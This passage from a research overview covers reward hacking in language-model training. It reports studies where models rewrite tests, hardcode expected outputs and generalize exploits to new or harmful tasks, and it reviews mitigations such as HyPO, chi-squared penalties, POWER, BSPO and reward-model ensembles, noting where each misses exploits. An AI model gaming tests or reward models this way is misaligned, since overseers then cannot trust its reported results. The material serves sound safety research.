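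Copying isn't inevitable. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever exploited the test, even after seeing the same examples and going through the same online training.

### From one exploit to another

An agent that has copied one exploit may also use others that its data never contained. Khalifa and colleagues tested their trained models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with some of the tests visible. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a monitoring model flagged as exploits rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models had learned to rewrite the test when solving the puzzles, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected outputs into their programs.

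Both models had already been through online training, so fixed data wasn't the only cause. Qwen3-8B's rate was 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% after online training. Penalizing exploits during online training also reduced their spread to HumanEval, from 38% to 15% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* similarly describes models that learned exploit skills through reinforcement learning, applied them to new tasks and could pass them on to other models.

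Supervised training alone can have this effect. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues built a dataset made up mostly of deliberately chosen, low-stakes exploits. According to Thaman's summary, models fine-tuned on it exploited new kinds of task and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated situations.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) repeated the fine-tuning with GPT-4.1 in *Inoculation Prompting* and added a control dataset of very similar examples without the exploits. Only training on the exploits produced broadly misaligned answers, which suggests that fine-tuning itself wasn't the cause.

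*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tests more directly whether mild exploits lead to worse ones, using 8,993 model-written tasks whose exploits would do different amounts of harm. Each prompt explains how the reward works, so the model has the information to judge whether an exploit could succeed. Fine-tuning on mildly harmful exploits greatly increased successful exploits on tasks where the harm was serious. Human reviewers found that only 88% of the exploitable tasks worked as intended, so some of the individual measurements are unreliable.

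Unlike ordinary collections of runs, where exploits are rare, these datasets consist largely of exploits. They show that exploiting can generalize without online feedback, but not whether a 1% share of exploits would be enough.

### Honest answers, exploit-minded reasoning

Removing every exploit from the training data worked for Khalifa and colleagues, but it doesn't always work. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025), training a model only on honest solutions made it exploit tests more often.

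Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a few visible tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass them all only by treating the wrong case specially. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and the model special-cased 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining exploits with an AI judge and by hand. This left 146 examples.

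Training on these examples with the original system prompt made exploits less common, as expected, but training on them without the system prompt made exploits more common on new problems of the same kind.

This probably happened because the honest answers still contained reasoning shaped by the missing prompt. Half of them mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of the tests was wrong. The model learned to reason this way without being asked to, and that reasoning sometimes led to an exploit.

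A simplified calculation shows how this can outweigh the honest endings. The probability of an exploit depends on how often the model focuses on the tests and how often it then exploits them. All the percentages here are invented:

| Model | Focuses on the tests | Exploits after focusing on them | Exploits otherwise | Total exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely exploits, before training | 10% | 40% | 2% | 5.8% |
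| Rarely exploits, after training | 50% | 25% | 1% | 13% |
| Often exploits, before training | 60% | 80% | 2% | 49% |
| Often exploits, after training | 50% | 50% | 1% | 26% |

Training makes both models less likely to exploit once they have focused on the tests. The first model's exploit rate still rises because it focuses on the tests far more often after training. The second model already focused on them often before training, so its exploit rate falls.

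The experiments with other models fit this pattern. Training on GPT-4o-mini's answers without the system prompt raised GPT-4o's exploit rate but lowered the rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started high. Every model had a higher exploit rate after this training than after training with the prompt. Because the effect carried over between models, it can't come entirely from hidden traces that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up.

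The experiment does not show whether the reasoning is necessary, though training on the programs alone would. The dataset is also small, and each task takes a single response. Still, the experiment suggests why removing exploits may have worked better in the puzzle experiment, where no prompt had pushed o4-mini toward cheating and the remaining solutions probably contained less reasoning about how to cheat.

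A training prompt can also make exploits less likely. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on programs that were all exploits. When the training prompts included an instruction to exploit the tests, the model exploited them less often in evaluation than when it was trained on the same programs without the instruction. The instruction could explain the exploits, whereas Azarbal and colleagues had removed the instruction that explained the reasoning. The same recorded behavior can therefore teach different habits depending on the prompt.

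### Offline preference training for agents

All these experiments used supervised fine-tuning. No published study appears to have trained agents on fixed trajectories with DPO or offline reinforcement learning and compared their exploit counts with those from an online run in the same environment. Sahoo and colleagues came closest by running DPO before online training, but they used single-response math problems and their measure of exploitation was unreliable.

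Training on a filtered log could be more dangerous with DPO than with supervised fine-tuning. Suppose that developers pair every passing run in the earlier table with every failing run on the same task, and that tasks within each group have the same pass rates. Exploits then make up 7.7% of the winners, compared with 3.3% of the data for supervised fine-tuning. The share rises because easy tasks have few failures to pair with their honest passes. On the harder tasks, an exploit is the winner in a third of the pairs, and most of the losers in those pairs are presumably honest attempts. DPO would train the model away from these failed attempts as well as toward the exploits.

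The same method could also discourage exploits if developers checked the runs properly and labelled those containing exploits as losers. Supervised fine-tuning on passing runs can exclude exploits from the training data, but it can't train the model against them.

The puzzle environment would be a good place to compare the methods, since its true reward takes little compute to calculate. Researchers could train copies of the same starting model with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or online training, with and without exploits in the recorded runs. Counting exploits before and after a further stage of online training would show how many each method had taught directly and how many it had only made easier to find.

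### How far "cannot discover" holds

An agent can't learn from a log whether a new workspace contains the answers. But it learns how to act on what it sees, and it will see new things once deployed.

In the earlier example of an answer file left in the workspace, the untrained agent carried out the whole exploit 0.4% of the time. Now suppose it trains on runs from other workspaces, in which agents opened similar files and used the contents. This might raise its probability of opening the file from 10% to 50%, and of using the answers from 25% to 75%. With the other two steps unchanged, the exploit's probability becomes

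20% × 50% × 75% × 80% = 6%.

The agent would then exploit about one in 17 such workspaces at deployment, even though none of the recorded runs came from them. If online training followed, a step with 256 attempts would contain about 15 rewarded exploits instead of one.

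## Constraints that narrow what training can reach

Some changes to a training method reduce the number of exploits it can reach. They may limit drift toward responses missing from the data, reduce the effect of a few unreliable labels, or keep the policy away from text that the reward model scores inaccurately. These constraints usually suppress some good responses too, because training provides little information about which unfamiliar responses are bad.

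### A drift penalty on new samples

Nothing in DPO's loss directly penalizes a response that gains probability outside the dataset. Song and colleagues add the missing penalty in HyPO (hybrid preference optimization). Each training step has three parts:

1. Compute the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs.
2. Have the current policy write new responses to prompts from the dataset, and compute log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] for each.
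3. Update the policy to lower the DPO loss plus λ times the sum of log π(y) · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over the new responses, treating the log ratio as a constant.

HyPO's added term lowers the probability of any sampled response that has become more likely than it was under the reference policy. The push gets stronger as the probability grows, from 0.7 for a response that has doubled in probability to 9.2 for one that has gone from one in a million to 1%. The new responses don't need labels, so HyPO needs neither a reward model nor a critic. Unlike offline DPO, however, it has to generate text at every step.

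On Reddit summaries, averaged over three random seeds, HyPO drifted less than DPO and wrote better answers:

| Pythia model | Method | Win rate (GPT-4) | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.2% | 45 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.4% | 27 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.4% | 69 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.5% | 49 |

The win rates varied by up to 2.5 points between seeds, so the gain is clearer for the larger model. HyPO's win rate was still lower than PPO's. In a test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO lowered the score on the chat benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09.

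The penalty works only on responses that the policy samples. With 64 new responses per step, an exploit with a 1% probability appears in about half of the steps, but one with a 0.01% probability appears in fewer than one step in 100. HyPO can therefore stop an exploit from dominating the policy's responses, but may still leave it far more likely than it was at the start, so any later online training would be more likely to sample it.

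### Reweighting old pairs and imitating winners

Nguyen and colleagues approximate the same penalty without generating any text. Their importance-weighted DPO, which stopped the decline in their summarization experiment, multiplies the update on each pair by

[π(w)/π_ref(w)] · [π(l)/π_ref(l)].

If the winner has become half as likely as it was and the loser a tenth as likely, the weight is 0.05 and the pair hardly affects training any more. This probably also weakens the squeezing effect.

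The weights can become extreme for long responses. If each of 100 tokens becomes 5% more likely, the response becomes about 131 times as likely. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weights, and a moderate cap worked best. A low cap keeps the updates small, while a high one lets a few pairs dominate training.

With Llama-3.2-3B and a very weak penalty (β = 0.01), the weighted method stopped drifting at about 30 nats. On Anthropic's conversations, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the dataset's winners 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. But the weights can only halt drift, not reverse it. If most of the probability has already moved to a response outside the data, every pair has a weight near zero, so no update brings the probability back. HyPO would sample that response and lower its probability.

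Another inexpensive option is to keep imitating the winners during preference training. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add a supervised term to the DPO loss:

DPO loss − η · β · (average log probability of the winners).

The added supervised term discourages DPO from shifting probability away from the winners and onto responses outside the data. Liu and colleagues derive the term from a cautious objective, in which the policy is chosen to do as well as possible under a reward model that fits the comparisons but scores that policy as low as possible. Changing β alone alters how strongly DPO pushes on each pair, but the supervised term can also change the direction of the update.

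GPT-4 preferred two 7-billion-parameter models trained this way over their DPO counterparts in 56% and 54% of comparisons. With 150 comparisons each, the standard error is about four points, so neither result is convincing alone. Scores on two chat benchmarks also rose, in some cases by very little. The *GroupDPO* run on math problems described earlier is stronger evidence that such a term prevents collapse.

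In the linear example where drift helped, adding the supervised term with a weight of 0.1 lowers the share of y3, the best response, from 98.9% to about 89% when β is 1. The term would lower the share of an exploit in y3's place by the same amount. If the winners are padded or sycophantic, imitating them also teaches those habits more directly.

### Why a chi-squared penalty stops rare exploits

KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y), so even an enormous ratio adds little. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself:

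½ · (average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's samples − 1).

The table compares the two penalties at β = 0.1 in the three-response example. Each row raises the probability of one response and keeps the other two in their original proportions.

| Change | Growth in probability | Gain in proxy reward | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better response from 10% to 94% | 9.4 times | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
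| Exploit from one in a million to 0.1% | 1,000 times | 0.002 | 0.0006 | 0.05 |
| Exploit from one in a million to 1% | 10,000 times | 0.02 | 0.008 | 5 |
| Exploit from one in a million to 50% | 500,000 times | 0.98 | 0.62 | 12,500 |

The chi-squared penalty is only twice the KL penalty for the better response, but it is far larger for the exploit. It exceeds the exploit's gain in reward well before the exploit becomes common.

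Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, combine the two penalties. If rewards span a range R, the optimal policy under KL alone can make a response up to about exp(R/β) times as likely. Under the combined penalty the limit is roughly 1 + R/β. In the three-response example, where R is 2 and β is 0.1, the limits are about 485 million and 21. The optimal policies for the flawed proxy reward are then very different:

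| Penalty | β | Ordinary | Better | Exploit | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.1 | 0.2% | 3% | 97% | −0.95 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 0.1 | 61% | 39% | 0.002% | 0.20 |
| Chi-squared plus KL | 0.01 | 0% | 99.98% | 0.02% | 0.50 |

At β = 0.1, the combined penalty is safe but gives up much of the possible improvement. Because the exploit stays rare, developers can lower β to 0.01 and recover nearly all of that improvement. The exploit would reach half of the output only if β fell to about 0.000003. Huang and colleagues construct a similar problem and prove that no value of β lets DPO match this result, because a penalty strong enough to suppress the exploit also blocks useful learning.

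Their offline version, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), takes the DPO loss and replaces each log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] with

π(y)/π_ref(y) + log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

χPO provably needs only single-policy coverage, but the extra term in its loss alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the data compare only the ordinary response with the better one. At β = 0.1, the policy in the second row of the table fits a reward gap of 0.5 between them. A policy that gives the ordinary response 4.5%, the better one 15.9% and the exploit 79.6% fits the same gap with the same loss.

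The proof excludes this second policy by assuming a bound on the implicit rewards of all responses, including those outside the data. The policy would make the exploit 796,000 times as likely as before, giving it an implicit reward of about 80,000. Huang and colleagues say that developers can enforce the bound by clipping, but their loss clips only pairs in the dataset. The policy can therefore still drift to an unseen response unless another property of the policy class prevents it.

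In Nguyen and colleagues' summarization experiment, χPO was the only earlier method that avoided overoptimization at β = 0.01. But in their test on Anthropic's conversations, its win rate was 67.2%, four points below DPO's.

### Discounting labels on rare comparisons

The guarantee for χPO also assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses in the data. Rashidinejad and Tian drop this assumption in their examples where, by chance, a poor response wins its only comparison or a good response loses its only one. Their remedy has a separate component for each case.

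The first, POWER, replaces the drift penalty with a bonus for spreading probability over many responses, with less weight on long ones. It also uses the same kind of cautious reward model as Liu and colleagues. The resulting loss resembles DPO's but averages log probabilities over each response's length and adds a supervised term on the winners. A poor response that wins once in 100 comparisons contributes only 1% of that term, and good responses contribute the rest. For the construction behind the earlier Type I example, Rashidinejad and Tian prove that POWER finds the best available policy if the supervised term has enough weight. With 100 comparisons, the weight must exceed about 0.05.

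POWER doesn't protect a good response that loses its only comparison, because that response never appears among the winners. For this Type II case, Rashidinejad and Tian let the labels change during training. Each label starts at 1, which means full trust in the rater's choice, and gradually moves toward the value at which the pair would no longer change the policy.

How far the policy moves depends on whether the policy or the label changes faster. Suppose there are two pairs of responses, and the starting policy has no preference within either pair. One pair supplies 99% of the comparisons and the other 1%, and the same response always wins within each pair. If labels adjust at a tenth of the policy's learning rate, the policy ends up with an 84% preference for the winner of the common pair but only 51% for the winner of the rare one, because the rare pair's label reaches the policy's current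 preference before the policy has moved much.

Nearly every pair in real datasets is rare by this standard, and the mathematical examples don't show how reliably the method identifies untrustworthy labels in such data.

Rashidinejad and Tian compared the methods using versions of Llama-3-8B and two sets of prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after training on either existing datasets written by other models or pairs the starting model wrote itself.

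| Method | HelpSteer2, existing pairs | HelpSteer2, own pairs | UltraFeedback, existing pairs | UltraFeedback, own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| DPO with a supervised term | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER with changing labels | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

χPO did about as well as DPO on the model's own pairs and much worse on existing ones, as its assumption would suggest. The runs on existing pairs also started from a weaker model, however, so the source of the data may not be the only reason.

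The full method came first in all four settings, with the largest gain on the small existing HelpSteer2 set of about 7,000 pairs. Chance labels should matter most in small datasets, but length normalization may account for part of the gain. SimPO, which also averages over length but lacks the other protections, reached a 25.4% win rate on HelpSteer2, about halfway between DPO and the full method. These win rates don't measure how many chance labels the method corrected.

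### Staying within familiar text

Online training needs a different kind of protection, because the reward model scores responses during training and can score some too highly. Dai and colleagues' method, BSPO, restricts the policy to text resembling the reward model's training data. It does this by discouraging unsupported tokens, which are those that the reward model's next-token predictor gives almost no probability.

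After an unsupported token, BSPO trains PPO's critic to predict the lowest possible value instead of its usual target. Partial responses that tend to lead to such tokens also lose value, so the policy learns to avoid them. If the policy uses only supported tokens, their values match those in ordinary training. Under these conditions, Dai and colleagues prove that the policy improves steadily until it reaches the supported policy with the highest learned reward.

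A KL penalty applies to familiar and unfamiliar text alike, whereas BSPO lets the policy move far from its starting point as long as it stays within familiar text. BSPO adds little computation because one network predicts both the reward and the next token. With all three proxy sizes, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, it reached a higher gold reward than PPO with and without a KL penalty, PPO with a capped proxy reward, and two ensembles of four reward models. Most of these other methods overoptimized.

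The gold model that stood in for people in this test is more consistent than real raters. The method also assumes that the reward model is accurate on familiar text, although the proxy misjudged about a quarter of the supported pairs. An unfamiliar prompt may have no supported response.

BSPO can also miss exploits because it checks one token at a time. It would probably block an answer consisting of a lone "{", unless the preference data contained similar answers. But the exploit that takes six one-in-ten choices could pass, because every token is reasonably common. So could an extremely long answer made of ordinary sentences.

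### When several reward models share an error

Developers can also train several reward models and give less reward to responses on which the models disagree, either by using the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. In the three-response example, suppose three of four models score the exploit at 2 and the fourth scores it at −1. Using the lowest score ranks the exploit below an ordinary answer, so training no longer favors it.

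This works when the models make different mistakes. If each has an independent 30% chance of overrating a response, all four will do so less than 1% of the time. But if the error comes from a bias in their shared training data, they may all make it, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the rating is reliable.

The 2023 work that introduced reward model ensembles found large benefits with synthetic labels. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human preference data and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't prevent several exploits that the researchers examined in detail. Dai and colleagues also observed overoptimization with ensembles, which they attribute to the models overrating the same unfamiliar responses.

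In a 2026 test, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* replaced a policy's single evaluator with an ensemble during training on grade-school math. The reward rose more smoothly, but late in the run accuracy still fell while the ensemble's reward kept increasing. The policy had apparently learned to write wrong answers that the ensemble as a whole scored highly.

Running four reward models also takes about four times as much computation as running one. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that need less, in which the models share most of their network and differ only in a final layer or in small sets of added weights (LoRA). In one comparison, the added weights gave better protection than separate final layers. Averaging the weights of several models into one also reduces the computation to that of a single reward model, but the resulting single score can't show whether the original models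 disagree.

### Lost improvement and common exploits

A tighter constraint isn't always better. Lee and colleagues argue that a fixed β constrains training too much on some preference pairs and too little on others. For each pair, their method estimates whether a slightly lower or higher β would separate the winner from the loser more clearly, then trains with that value. It extrapolates from the next-token scores of the current and reference policies, which requires no extra run of either model. The method beat most of the DPO variants tested on chat benchmarks, which suggests that using the same penalty for every pair prevents some improvement. However, those benchmarks wouldn't reveal an increase in rare exploits.

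Most of the evidence for these constraints comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, released in 2023 or 2024. No published test appears to compare these constraints on a current frontier model. Larger models may need less protection against accidental drift, but they may also be better at finding exploits in familiar text.

Constraints based on coverage offer little protection against an exploit that is already common. In the three-response example, the combined penalty at β = 0.01 let the better response's probability rise from 10% to almost 100%. A sycophantic answer with the same starting probability and proxy reward would become just as likely. Preventing this requires labels that count against sycophancy, just as stopping an agent from copying leaked answers may require removing the file that contains them.
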